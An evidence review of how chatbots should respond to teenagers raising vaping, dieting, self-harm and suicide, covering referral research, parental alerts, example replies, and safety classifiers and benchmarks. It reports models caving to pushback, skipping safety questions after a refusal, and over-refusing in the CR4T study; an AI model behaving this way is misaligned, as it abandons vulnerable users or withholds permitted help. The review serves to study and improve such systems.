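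A bad rule in a popular chatbot can harm far more people than a bad counsellor can, because it affects everyone who triggers it. Trials are poor at detecting rare harms. If researchers gave a chatbot to 1,500 teenagers and saw no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 500 (3 ÷ 1,500, a standard approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit). Among a million teenagers, that would be 2,000 cases. Companies therefore need to keep checking real conversations after release, as Tessa's designers did during development. A company can, however, correct a bad reply for everyone at once.

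#### Privacy, availability and patience

The best evidence that privacy makes teenagers more honest comes from an experiment that Charles Turner and colleagues reported in 1998. They randomly assigned 1,690 American boys and young men aged 15 to 19 to answer questions on paper or on a computer with headphones. Those who used the computer were at least three times as likely to report injecting drugs or having sex with other males. A chatbot may get similarly honest answers, which it needs to give useful advice. But it stores what teenagers write and may alert their parents, and teenagers who know this may be less frank.

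Availability matters because many teenagers get no help. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* cites figures that 18% of American 12- to 17-year-olds had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of those got no mental health care. For them, the alternative to a chatbot is often nothing, so trials that used a waiting list as the comparison are a fairer guide than trials that used usual treatment. This argument is weaker for a teenager who stops seeing a counsellor because the chatbot is easier to talk to.

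There is little direct evidence about patience. A counsellor may lose patience, but a model can explain for the tenth time, without sounding irritated, why no dose of MDMA is reliably safe. However, when a teenager keeps pushing, current models are more likely to give in than to respond angrily, so a company that wants to use this advantage has to train its model to stay friendly without changing its answer.

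## How should a chatbot direct a teenager to other people for help?

A chatbot can't sit with a suicidal teenager or take her to hospital, so at some point it has to put her in touch with someone who can. Chatbots usually do this by showing her the number of a crisis line, but many people ignore such numbers, and suicidal teenagers have particular reasons to. Helping her decide whom to talk to, what to say and when looks more promising, though the evidence comes mostly from studies of each step separately.

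### Why a phone number may not be enough

Suicidal adolescents with the most severe symptoms are often the least likely to seek help, according to *When Self-Reliance Is Not Safe*. In *Suicidal Feelings Interferes with Help-Seeking in Bullied Adolescents*, a survey of 9,484 Japanese adolescents, Kitagawa, Shimodera and colleagues (2014) found that suicidal feelings interfered with asking for help. *Help-seeking before and after episodes of self-harm* covers English pupils who had harmed themselves. Of those who answered, 17% said they hadn't wanted help beforehand, and 5% said they hadn't looked for it because they wanted to die.

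*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) tested a prompt that tries to persuade people to use crisis services instead of only giving them a number. For two weeks, 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered short surveys on their phones. When someone reported an intention to die, ResourceBot offered crisis services, asked what might stop the person from using them and responded to that concern. It appeared 221 times, to 36 people, who answered it 87% of the time. None of them reported using a crisis service afterwards. Their main reasons were that it wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things alone and that it would take too much time or effort. However, a rating of 2 out of 10 for intent was enough to trigger ResourceBot, so many of these people may not have been in crisis.

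Coppersmith and colleagues adapted the method from an earlier trial, where it had worked better. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested it among users of a mental health app called Koko, and it raised the use of crisis services by 23% (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*).

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline has a self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 70% of those who take it have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 people aged 16 or over who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to call, and asked them what put them off. The most common answer was that their problems weren't serious enough. A random half then read a message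 written for their particular worry, and the rest read the helpline's standard advice.

Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message clicked a link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given the standard advice. The tailoring didn't help, but surprisingly, about a third of these reluctant people still clicked. Everyone in the trial had to say what was putting them off, then finished with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Either of these steps may have mattered more than the message, although people who finish a study may also be more willing to click.

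### Suicide prevention adverts

A reply that contains only a warning and a hotline number is a little like a suicide prevention billboard. Klimes-Dougan, Lee and Houri (2009), in *Suicide Prevention with Adolescents*, randomly assigned 426 adolescents to see a simulated billboard of this kind, a 30-second television advert or nothing. Those who saw the advert knew more about depression, but the billboard group were less likely to favour seeking help and endorsed more unhealthy ways of coping. The researchers were especially concerned about the effect on adolescents who already had depressive or suicidal symptoms. *Suicide Prevention Public Service Announcements* (2010) reports largely similar results from 279 young adults.

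It wasn't clear whether the billboard's format or its wording was at fault. Klimes-Dougan, Wright and Klingbeil (2016), in *Suicide Prevention Public Service Announcements Impact Help-Seeking Attitudes*, showed university students one of two billboards for five seconds. The original read "Prevent suicide. Treat depression." and the new one read "Stop depression from taking another life." Both included advice to see a doctor. The students then rated how often they would take steps such as telling a suicidal friend to call a hotline. The average rating was 2.64 out of 4 after the original billboard, 2.81 after the new one and 2.83 after a television advert.

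The difference between the billboards is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so wording seems to matter somewhat. All of these experiments measured attitudes right after people saw the advert, and none measured whether anyone sought help. They are weak evidence about the effect of giving a hotline number in a chat, but a good reason to test the message on depressed teenagers before showing it to millions of them.

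### What crisis services achieve

People who contact a crisis service often feel better by the end. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) cites studies of crisis lines in which young people's depression and suicidal thoughts eased during the contact. In an evaluation of the American lifeline's online chat by Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2021), about two-thirds of suicidal users said the chat had helped, and slightly under half said they felt less suicidal.

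These studies had no comparison group, because researchers can't ethically leave a random half of suicidal callers unanswered. Some people would have calmed down anyway, but the results are still good enough to justify offering the number, as long as the chatbot offers other help too.

Teenagers who won't phone a stranger may be willing to write to one. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (2023), Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues studied Krisenchat, a German service that offers counselling by text message and can recommend a doctor or a trusted adult. In the United States, a feasibility trial tested a single session of crisis response planning with 51 teenagers aged 14 to 18 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. One version took place by chat. The University of Illinois Chicago reports that about 40% of participants had no suicidal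 thoughts in the week before the follow-up, but the trial was too small to show how much of this was due to the sessions.

### Whom teenagers already tell

In *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, Fox, Bettis and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had been in mental health treatment and had hurt themselves or had suicidal thoughts. Of those with suicidal thoughts, 78% had told someone about them, most often a friend and least often a paediatrician.

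A friend can be a great comfort but may not know what to do. In one study that Brausch and colleagues cite, only 12% of friends who heard about self-harm suggested telling an adult. In another study they cite, 62.5% of adolescents in hospital after a suicide attempt had tried to talk to their parents about their feelings before the attempt and felt that their parents hadn't listened. A chatbot that tells a teenager to talk to her parents may therefore be suggesting something she has already tried.

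### A supported referral

Saltz and Leibowicz wrote *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) as background reading for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held at OpenAI's offices, and lightly revised it afterwards. They point out that telling someone to call a hotline is not a safety plan. A safety plan is a written list, made with the person at risk, of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and ways to keep dangerous things out of reach. They also describe the warm handoff, in which one professional introduces a patient directly to the next, and cite research in which this worked better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Workshop participants thought nobody had really worked out how a chatbot could make a warm handoff.

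A chatbot that can't transfer a call can still help a teenager reach other people. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbots act as a bridge to other people and keep talking to users while referring them. The proposal is untested, and several of the paper's authors have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot. By contrast, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd and colleagues, 2025) found that one open model became less likely to invite more conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk.

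Suppose a 15-year-old writes at midnight that everyone would be better off without her. When the chatbot asks, she says she thinks about killing herself most nights, but has no plan and will be safe tonight.

The chatbot could begin by asking the teenager whether there is anyone she would feel safe telling. This is better than suggesting her mother, because she may think of an aunt or a football coach. If she names only a friend, the chatbot can ask whether the friend would go with her to an adult.

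If the teenager can't think of anyone to contact, the chatbot can offer a few options, such as the school counsellor, her doctor or a crisis line she can text. It should briefly tell her what will happen if she contacts each one, since "get professional help" gives her little idea of what she is agreeing to.

Next, it can help her write the first sentence. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest practising a crisis call, and the American Academy of Pediatrics lists rehearsal for relationships as a possible benefit of chatbots for young adolescents. She might want to write "i've been a bit down lately", which a busy adult could brush aside. "I've been thinking about killing myself and I need help telling Mum" is much harder to misunderstand. She should change the words until they sound like hers.

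Then they can agree on a time, perhaps before her first lesson tomorrow, and on what she will do if the counsellor is out. People are more likely to act on an intention when they have decided when and where they will act. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that such plans had an average effect size of 0.65. The chatbot should also agree with her on what she will do if she feels worse before morning.

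If the chatbot remembers the plan, it can ask how the conversation went when she next writes, even if she writes about homework. If the counsellor was kind but did nothing, she needs someone else to turn to, and she may need to hear that it was worth telling someone. An app could also send her a reminder, but the reminder shouldn't mention suicide, because her classmates could see it on her locked screen.

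### When a parent is the danger

Advising a teenager to tell a parent can be dangerous if that parent hits or sexually abuses her. If the chatbot asks who she feels safe with, she can leave someone out without explaining why. If she says that home isn't safe, the chatbot should ask whether she is in danger now. If she is, she needs emergency services and, if she can get out, should go to a neighbour or another place where there are people.

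If a girl says a parent is abusing her and she isn't in immediate danger, the chatbot can suggest a relative outside the home, a school counsellor or a child protection helpline. It shouldn't suggest that she confront the parent, assume that the other parent will believe her, or promise that an adult will keep her secret. In the United States, teachers and doctors generally have to report suspected abuse, and a girl who learns this only after she has spoken may feel tricked. Before she gives a helpline her name, she can ask what would happen if she reported the abuse.

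The chatbot should ask the teenager whether anyone else reads her phone. A company that sends alerts to parents also needs a way to withhold them when an alert about her suicidal thoughts could go to the man causing them. The company could have a trained person review the conversation before sending an alert, or let teenagers name a different adult when they set up the account.

### When she refuses

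A teenager who says no may be refusing only one kind of help. She might text a counsellor but not phone one, or tell her aunt but not her father. The chatbot can ask once what puts her off and give her an honest answer:

| What puts her off | What the chatbot could say |
|---|---|
| "It's not serious enough" | Thinking about suicide is serious enough, and many people with severe suicidal thoughts worry about this too. |
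| "They'll tell my parents" | It depends on whom she tells. She can ask about privacy before she says anything else. |
| "They'll send the police" | A crisis line may call emergency services if it believes her life is in immediate danger. She can ask when it does this. |
| "I'd rather handle it myself" | She can keep making her own decisions and still have someone who knows. |

In the Dutch trial, answers like these didn't persuade more people to click, so the chatbot shouldn't expect them to change her mind. If she still says no, it can leave the number with her and keep talking with her about whatever is wrong. It can also suggest a smaller step, such as asking someone to look after the tablets she has thought about taking. It can bring up getting help again later if she says things have got worse or mentions someone who has been kind to her.

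If a teenager is in immediate danger, because she has already taken something or has the means beside her and intends to use them tonight, the chatbot should tell her to call emergency services and go to another person now. Kaveladze and colleagues also think a chatbot should recommend emergency care even if the user objects. In an emergency, going to a parent she would rather not tell is better than going to nobody, unless that parent is the danger.

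The chatbot should judge whether a teenager is in immediate danger by what she says about tonight, since even specialists are poor at predicting suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who helped found the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk kill themselves over the next couple of years.

### Confidentiality and parental alerts

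Brausch and colleagues cite research in which about half of parents were unaware of their child's suicidal thoughts. A parent who gets an alert can stay with the child, lock up medicines and call a doctor, none of which a chatbot can do. Alerts failed in many of Common Sense Media's tests, but even reliable ones would have a drawback.

In the survey by Fox and colleagues, teenagers' most common reason for not being honest with therapists and doctors was fear that their parents would find out. Nearly half said that a mental health professional had told a parent without their permission or forced them to tell a parent themselves. Those who had only experienced this kind of disclosure were the most likely to hide things from a therapist afterwards. Many also reported more urges to hurt themselves and a worse relationship with their parents. Teenagers who had agreed to tell a parent, or had help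 doing so, mostly reported no effect on that relationship, and many said they had become more open in therapy.

This comparison probably exaggerates the harm of overriding a teenager. Therapists are more likely to do it when the danger is greatest, and those teenagers may have done worse anyway. The survey also relied on respondents' memories, and about 95% of those who gave their sex were female. But other research that Fox and colleagues cite also suggests some harm. In one study, fewer adolescents reported suicidal thoughts when a consent form warned that their parents might hear about them.

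Secret alerts aren't a good solution, because a teenager who discovers one has reason to stop confiding in the chatbot and perhaps in people too. Moore and colleagues point out that chats with a chatbot are not private or privileged, and that companies may store them or have staff read them. A company should tell teenagers in advance, in plain words, what triggers an alert and who gets it. Except in an emergency, the chatbot could give the girl a chance to tell her mother first and help her decide what to say. She would then have some control over how her mother finds out, as the teenagers did when their therapists worked with them.

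### A friend or a plain assistant?

A chatbot that sounds like a friend might be more able to persuade a teenager to seek help from others, or it might make other people seem less necessary. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed two chatbot conversations to 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. Both conversations were about a student whose group had ignored her ideas for a project. In one, the chatbot spoke as a friend, saying things like "I'm always here to listen to you, anytime". In the other, it was polite and supportive but said that AI has no feelings. Both chatbots encouraged the student to tell the group how she felt.

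| Preference | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like chatbot | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Plain chatbot | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These figures leave out the few who were unsure or wanted neither. Adolescents felt emotionally closer to the friend-like chatbot than to the plain one (3.62 versus 2.83 out of 5) and trusted it more (3.95 versus 3.64). Kim and colleagues concluded that adolescents found the two about equally helpful, because the difference wasn't statistically significant in their analysis. But the friend-like chatbot averaged 4.29 for helpfulness and the plain one 3.88, a wider gap than for trust, so adolescents may well have found the plain style less helpful.

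Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships, by about half a standard deviation, and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. They may have the fewest people to turn to, so a chatbot that says it will always be there could appeal most to the teenagers it should be helping to find someone else. But the participants only read the conversations, so the experiment can't show whether either style would make a teenager more dependent or more willing to talk to an adult.

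A company also doesn't have to choose between these two scripts. A chatbot can write "That sounds really painful, and I'm glad you told me" without claiming to care as a friend does. It can also use the trust that warmth earns to suggest someone to talk to. Neither chatbot in the experiment suggested anyone outside the student's own group.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning ones that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

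Providing a hotline number is enough to meet the referral requirement. From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. This count will measure how often chatbots displayed a number, but not whether anyone used it. ResourceBot, with 221 prompts and no reported calls, would have looked quite successful by that measure. Regulators could learn more by also asking how many users followed a link to a crisis service, which the Dutch researchers measured.

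The effect of the reminders is uncertain. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people, including young children, saw a system as less human and trusted it less when it was open about being an AI. But their own experiment used a chatbot that was plain throughout, not a friendly one interrupted by a notice. Many worrying conversations will also end before three hours have passed. A company could test the reminders by randomly varying their timing and wording, then asking teenagers later whether they had talked to anyone else about the problem. It should look particularly at what happens when a notice appears just after a teenager has said she wants to die. "I'm not a person" could feel like a rejection at that moment, unless the chatbot then helps her reach another person.

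## What does a reply built on this evidence look like?

A reply built on this evidence is usually short. It contains an honest opinion, a question about anything that sounds dangerous and one thing to do next, without shaming the teenager. In an emergency, it contains only direct instructions. The four teenagers described here are invented. Researchers have tested many parts of these replies separately, often on adults, but nobody has tested a whole reply.

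### A 15-year-old whose friends vape

A boy writes at six o'clock, "going to a friends tonight and they all vape. someones gonna offer me one, what do i do".

A moralising reply might be: "Vaping is illegal at your age and it destroys your lungs. You must say no. Anyone who offers you a vape isn't a real friend." This gives him an order and insults people he likes, but doesn't tell him what to say to them. He will probably defend his friends, and may end up defending vaping too.

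A permissive reply might be: "Totally your call! Most people your age have tried it, and one go won't hurt. Have fun tonight!" The claim about his age group is false for American tenth-graders, most of whom, as of 2025, had never used nicotine, alcohol or cannabis. The reply also gives him no reason to refuse, although he seems to be looking for a way to say no.

The evidence-based reply has five sentences:

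| Sentence | Finding behind it | Who took part in the research |
|---|---|---|
| "It's your decision, and I think you'd be better off not trying it." | Telling readers that the choice was theirs made a health message feel less controlling. A Brazilian course that dropped its advice not to drink led more pupils to start. | University students for the reminder of choice. Pupils aged about 12 for the advice, though no trial isolated it. |
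| "Nicotine is very addictive, and it's easier not to start than to stop." | Adverts about addiction left teenagers less open to vaping. | Teenagers aged 13 to 17, but the main measure was how open they felt. |
| "If someone holds one out, you could say 'nah, I'm good' and change the subject." | Courses that practise refusing drugs have often reduced drug use. People also act on their intentions more often when they have planned when and how. | Teenagers for the courses, which lasted many lessons. Mostly students and other adults for the plans. |
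| "Is anyone going who doesn't vape either?" | Young people often overestimate how many of their peers take drugs. | Nobody has tested this question. Trials that corrected such estimates mostly involved university students. |
| "If you like, tell me what they'd say next and we can practise." | Pupils on the more successful courses practised with each other. | Teenagers, but with a teacher and classmates. |

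The reply leaves out the survey figure because it wouldn't describe the friends he is seeing tonight. The reply also makes it easier for him to write again tomorrow if he does take the vape, because he wouldn't have to admit to disobeying an order, as he would after the moralising reply.

### A 14-year-old who wants to eat almost nothing

A girl writes, "i want to be thin by summer. how do i get through the day eating basically nothing".

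A moralising reply might be: "Starving yourself is vain and selfish. Girls die doing this, and your parents would be devastated. Eat your dinner." This frightens and shames her, and she may feel unable to follow the instruction. A permissive reply might be: "Your body, your rules! If eating less makes you feel confident, go for it, and stop if you feel ill." This endorses the plan and leaves a 14-year-old to judge when she has become ill, even though it contains no dieting tips.

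| Sentence of the evidence-based reply | Finding behind it | Who took part in the research |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't help you eat that little, because it could make you seriously ill." | The chatbot Tessa gave dieting advice that could fuel an eating disorder. | Nobody has tested this refusal. The concern comes from clinicians and from people who have had eating disorders. |
| "It sounds as if you're really unhappy with your body." | Teenagers more often quit cannabis after sessions in which counsellors put into words what they seemed to mean. | Teenagers in London, in a study that couldn't show cause and effect and wasn't about food. |
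| "Have you eaten today, and have you fainted or had any chest pain?" | Clinicians check for immediate danger first. | Nobody has tested this question in a chat. |
| "Even if you feel fine, a doctor should check how your body is coping." | An eating disorder needs treatment, which a chatbot can't provide. | This is medical judgement, and nobody has tested the sentence. |
| "Which adult would you feel safest telling, and shall we work out your first sentence?" | A single session with a chatbot seemed to help people start treatment for an eating disorder. | 60 people aged 16 and over who were already waiting for treatment. |

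The reply leaves out the best-tested approach, the Body Project's arguments against thinness as an ideal, because that programme was for prevention and this girl may already be ill. The chatbot should find out whether she is in danger before discussing beauty ideals. If she says she has fainted or has chest pain, the chatbot should tell her that she needs medical help now, without asking what she thinks about getting it.

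### A 16-year-old who self-harms and won't tell anyone

A girl writes, "ive been hurting myself since march. nobody knows and im not telling anyone so dont bother".

A moralising reply might be, "Think what this would do to your mother. You need to stop, and you need to tell her tonight." It adds guilt and assumes that her mother is safe to tell. A permissive reply might be, "That's okay, you don't have to tell anyone. Your secret is safe with me, and I'm always here for you." She would probably like this reply best, which makes it dangerous. It leaves her alone with the problem and promises privacy that the company may not provide. Mock and colleagues published a similar failure from their simulated conversations, in which a chatbot supported a teenager's secrecy about self-harm.

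| Sentence of the evidence-based reply | Finding behind it | Who took part in the research |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for telling me, because that can't have been easy to write." | People hide things from doctors who might judge them, and embarrassment keeps young people from seeking help. | Adults for the first finding and young people for the second, all in surveys or interviews. |
| "Do you have an injury now that needs treatment?" | Clinicians who helped design safety tests for chatbots expect this check. | Nobody has tested whether asking it in a chat helps. |
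| "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" | Asking about suicide does not seem to cause suicidal thoughts. | More than 2,000 high school students, who answered a written survey. |
| "I'm asking because what would help tonight depends on your answers." | People cooperated more with a respectful request that came with reasons. | Young adults, whom researchers had asked to eat Vegemite. |

The reply doesn't mention telling anyone yet, because she has just ruled that out and the chatbot can't know how urgent the situation is until she answers. The reply also doesn't tell her she is free to keep this to herself, because that would be bad advice if she planned to kill herself tonight.

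#### When she pushes back

She answers, "no and no. and if the next thing you say is talk to a trusted adult im deleting this". The chatbot could now go wrong by repeating the suggestion, or by apologising and agreeing that nobody needs to know.

Because she has answered both safety questions, it can slow down. If she had ignored the question about suicide, the chatbot would need to ask it again before moving on. Her refusal applies to one suggestion, so the next reply can drop that suggestion for now and still deal with tonight:

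| Sentence of the second reply | Finding behind it | Who took part in the research |
|---|---|---|
| "OK, I won't keep repeating it." | Making a warning more forceful doesn't seem to make it more effective. | Mostly young adults, in studies of frightening messages. |
| "I do still think it would help if one person knew." | Chatbots often abandoned a sound position when users pressed them. | Simulated teenagers only. |
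| "What do you think would happen if someone found out?" | Fear that parents would find out was teenagers' main reason for not being honest with therapists and doctors. | Teenagers aged 13 to 17, in a survey. Asking adults in two other studies what put them off calling a crisis line had mixed results. |
| "For tonight, could you put whatever you use somewhere that's hard to get to?" | Clinicians' safety plans include keeping dangerous things out of reach. | Nobody has tested this request from a chatbot. |
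| "If you're ever badly hurt, call an ambulance, even if you don't want anyone to know." | This is ordinary medical advice. | Nobody has tested the sentence. |

She may delete the app anyway. But she now has an instruction for the worst case, and the chatbot has told her its opinion once without making her agree. If she writes that her mother would panic and take her phone, they have something specific to discuss, such as whether an aunt might react more calmly.

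### A friend who won't wake up

A teenager writes, "my friend drank loads and hes passed out, he wont wake up". The reply should be: "Call an ambulance now and put the phone on speaker. Check whether he's breathing. If he isn't breathing normally, tell the operator, who will tell you what to do. If he is, roll him onto his side. Don't leave him alone."

This is ordinary first aid and doesn't depend on evidence from persuasion trials. Each sentence gives one action or one thing to check. Calling an ambulance comes first because a frightened teenager, who may also be drunk, might read only the first line.

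The approach that suits the boy with the vape would be harmful here. A chatbot might write: "That sounds really scary. Would you like to hear what can happen when someone drinks too much? What feels like the right next step for you?" Reading this takes time, and the last question implies that doing nothing is a reasonable choice. An order is also unlikely to annoy someone who has just asked for help.

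If the teenager writes back, "cant, we'll all be in so much trouble", the chatbot should give one reason and repeat the instruction to call: "Call anyway. He could stop breathing, and you can deal with the trouble tomorrow." Alcohol in his stomach can keep entering his blood after he has passed out, so he could get worse while his friends think he is sleeping it off. The chatbot can ask how everyone is feeling after the ambulance has come.

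### Putting these replies into a model

The easiest place to start is the system prompt, where a company could add: "If a user under 18 mentions self-harm, ask about injuries and ask directly about suicidal thoughts. If the user turns down a suggestion, drop the suggestion but still ask." The second instruction addresses a fault in the models that Mock and colleagues tested. Occasionally, the models recognised a risk but chose to skip or delay a safety step, almost always because the teenager had refused something.

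One line about age can change a model's answers. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions that a child might ask. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they suited a child aged 7 to 11. Scores rose by an average of 0.89 points when the wording suggested that a child was asking, and by 1.67 points when a system prompt gave the age range instead. Part of this rise is unsurprising, because the original prompts gave no sign that the answers should be written for a child. In simulated conversations of five exchanges, the line about age also improved the answers, but it didn't slow the decline in quality from one answer to the next.

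A second model can check what the first one writes. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents its teen safety policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download. A developer gives the model a policy and a piece of text, and it returns a label. The developer then decides how to respond, such as by blocking a reply at once or reviewing it later. According to OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, each policy comes with a set of test cases, so developers can check whether rewording it has made the labels less accurate.

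The policy on age-restricted goods might catch the permissive reply about vaping, and the one on harmful body ideals might catch the permissive reply about food. But none of the six policies covers shaming, so the moralising replies would probably pass, and none covers self-harm. A developer also has to decide which text to check, because a filter that blocked every message about vaping would stop the boy from getting any answer. OpenAI encourages developers to combine the policies with "thoughtful, age-appropriate responses", which a classifier can't write.

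### CR4T

An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, tested a system that rewrites a bad reply before the teenager sees it. The name stands for Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers. CR4T works in four steps:

1. A small classifier puts the teenager's message into one of five categories: sexual content and boundaries, abuse and social harm, self-harm and mental health, risky or illegal behaviour, and substance use. The chosen version was right about 85% of the time.
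2. The chatbot's own model writes a reply.
3. Two checks look for unsafe content and for refusals.
4. If the reply passes both checks, the teenager gets it unchanged. Otherwise, CR4T rewrites it under the rules for that category, which list what to remove and what to add.

The researchers gave 513 prompts, mostly from two existing safety tests for young users, to four fairly small models. Of the 2,052 replies, 262 failed a check, and nine in ten of those were refusals. CR4T turned 177 of the 262 into replies that were neither unsafe nor refusals. The researchers also tried rewriting every reply, good or bad:

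| Approach | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 25 | 237 |
| Rewriting every reply | 15 | 187 |
| Rewriting only replies that failed a check | 8 | 77 |

Rewriting every reply did worse because it sometimes turned an acceptable reply into a refusal. With Llama-3.1-8B, refusals rose from 17% to 25%. Targeted rewriting repaired only 31 of that model's 91 bad replies, compared with 95 of 99 for Qwen-2.5-7B. In the substance-use category, it repaired 37 of 58 bad replies.

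Two other models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, scored the 262 replies before and after. The average score rose from 3.65 to 4.09 out of 5 for constructive guidance and from 3.54 to 3.93 for useful information. These improvements are worthwhile if the scores are right, but no teenagers took part. The four models are also much weaker than the ones behind today's popular chatbots, which may refuse less often.

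CR4T's more basic limit is that it acts only on unsafe replies and refusals. A lecture about vaping is neither, so the boy would probably get it unchanged. If the chatbot answered the girl who self-harms warmly but never asked about suicide, that reply would probably go through unchanged too. Current models often leave out such questions, and a system like CR4T would need a third check, for missing safety steps, to catch these omissions.

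### CR4T's drug rule and a child-safety rubric

When CR4T rewrites a reply about drugs or alcohol, it removes guidance on getting them, using them or strengthening their effect, including doses and ways to hide them. It adds non-judgmental health information, encourages healthier ways of coping and suggests support where appropriate. This is close to the distinction between safety facts and operational detail, but "using" is a broad word. Advice to take breaks from dancing could protect a girl who plans to take MDMA, but a strict rewrite might delete it because it is guidance on use. Encouraging healthier ways of coping is more relevant to a boy who smokes cannabis to fall asleep than to one whose friends offer him a vape.

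Instead of rewriting replies, Arif and colleagues wrote a rubric for grading them. It scores each reply separately on safety, suitability for the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance, setting boundaries and, where relevant, fit with the child's culture. It has no category for drugs, so only its general criteria would apply to the vaping replies.

| Problem in a reply | CR4T's substance-use rule | Rubric of Arif and colleagues |
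|---|---|---|
| Shaming | A rewrite should be non-judgmental, but shaming alone doesn't trigger one | Lower score for emotional support |
| A bare refusal | Triggers a rewrite | Can score well for safety, but not overall |
| Nothing but a hotline number | No specific rule | Lower score when the child mentions self-harm |
| No mention of an adult | Adds a suggestion of support where appropriate | Lower score when the danger is serious |

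The rubric is better at catching the moralising replies, and its rule on hotlines fits the evidence that many people ignore a hotline number. It also exposed a common problem with advice to tell a parent. Of 65 replies to questions where a parent or relative might be causing harm, about a quarter recommended telling a parent or family member without any caution, and only 31% clearly suggested telling someone who wasn't involved.

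But a company shouldn't use the rubric on teenagers unchanged. It is for children aged 7 to 11, and under its self-harm rule the reply should tell the child to get a trusted adult's help immediately. That is right for an 8-year-old, but a judge applying the rule would mark down the second reply to the 16-year-old, which delays that suggestion so that she will keep answering. A judge following the rubric's advice on tone might also find the orders about the unconscious friend abrupt, although the rubric's health rules favour simple steps that keep the child safe.

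A company can also use a rubric to train a model, so that fewer replies need repair. Arif and colleagues had several models revise answers until they got full marks, then trained a small model on about 22,000 of those answers. Three people each compared 90 of the small model's answers with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, a larger model that had scored best in earlier tests. Each preferred the small model's answer 53 to 56 times and the larger model's 27 to 37 times. A company could do the same for teenagers, but would first need a rubric that clinicians and teenagers agree on. The researchers hadn't directly compared their judge's scores with experts' scores, so a model trained this way may also learn the judge's mistakes.

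### When nobody knows the user's age

Age makes little difference to some of these replies. A 30-year-old whose friend won't wake up needs the same instructions, and a 30-year-old who self-harms can answer the same two questions. Age matters more when a company gives adults information that it withholds from teenagers, or when the best next step is talking to a school counsellor.

OpenAI's policy is to use the teenage version of ChatGPT when it isn't confident of someone's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults can correct a mistake through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie or a government ID. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were given the teenage version. Some adults will reasonably not want to show a company their ID to ask about alcohol. They can keep using the teenage version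 without doing so, so the mistake is usually a nuisance for them, but a 14-year-old who gets an answer about fasting meant for adults could be seriously harmed.

A company can make this trade-off explicit. Suppose it decides that giving a teenager the adult answer about fasting is 19 times as bad as giving an adult the teenage answer. It should then give the teenage answer whenever the chance that the user is under 18 is above 5%, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 19). If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for a question about how winemakers choose grapes, the threshold is 50%. The figure of 19 is a judgement about values, so it can't come from a trial. Because the threshold depends on the question, the same user might get the adult answer about wine and the teenage answer about fasting, and one cut-off for a whole account is too crude.

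The chatbot can also use what the user has just written. Someone who mentions a maths teacher and a curfew is probably a teenager, whatever the account's date of birth. When the user's age would change the reply, the chatbot can ask for it, but it shouldn't ask in an emergency, such as when a friend is unconscious. Some teenagers will claim to be 18, so that answer shouldn't unlock anything dangerous. But someone who says she is 14 has little reason to lie, and the chatbot should believe her.

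### A kind reply that leaves out a safety step

Suppose a chatbot says to the girl who self-harms, "That sounds so hard. What's been going on?" She writes for half an hour and feels better, but the chatbot never asks about suicide. A tester who values trust might pass this conversation, but one who checks for required steps would fail it.

Mock and colleagues allow a partial pass when a chatbot handles one part of a response adequately but misses another important part. This is fairer than a simple pass or fail, but it doesn't show which part was missing. *SaplingGuard* (2026) scores each reply on a five-point scale, which has the same drawback. A middling score could mean a kind reply that leaves out the question or a cold reply that includes it, and a developer would need to fix different things in each case.

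*VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, has separate ratings for noticing the risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human care and being supportive. The kind conversation would do well on support but would probably get the worst rating, "high potential for harm", for failing to ask. A reply that shamed her could get that same rating for support, so a company couldn't excuse either fault by pointing to the other score. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) also distinguishes giving someone a crisis number from assessing her safety before directing her to a particular service.

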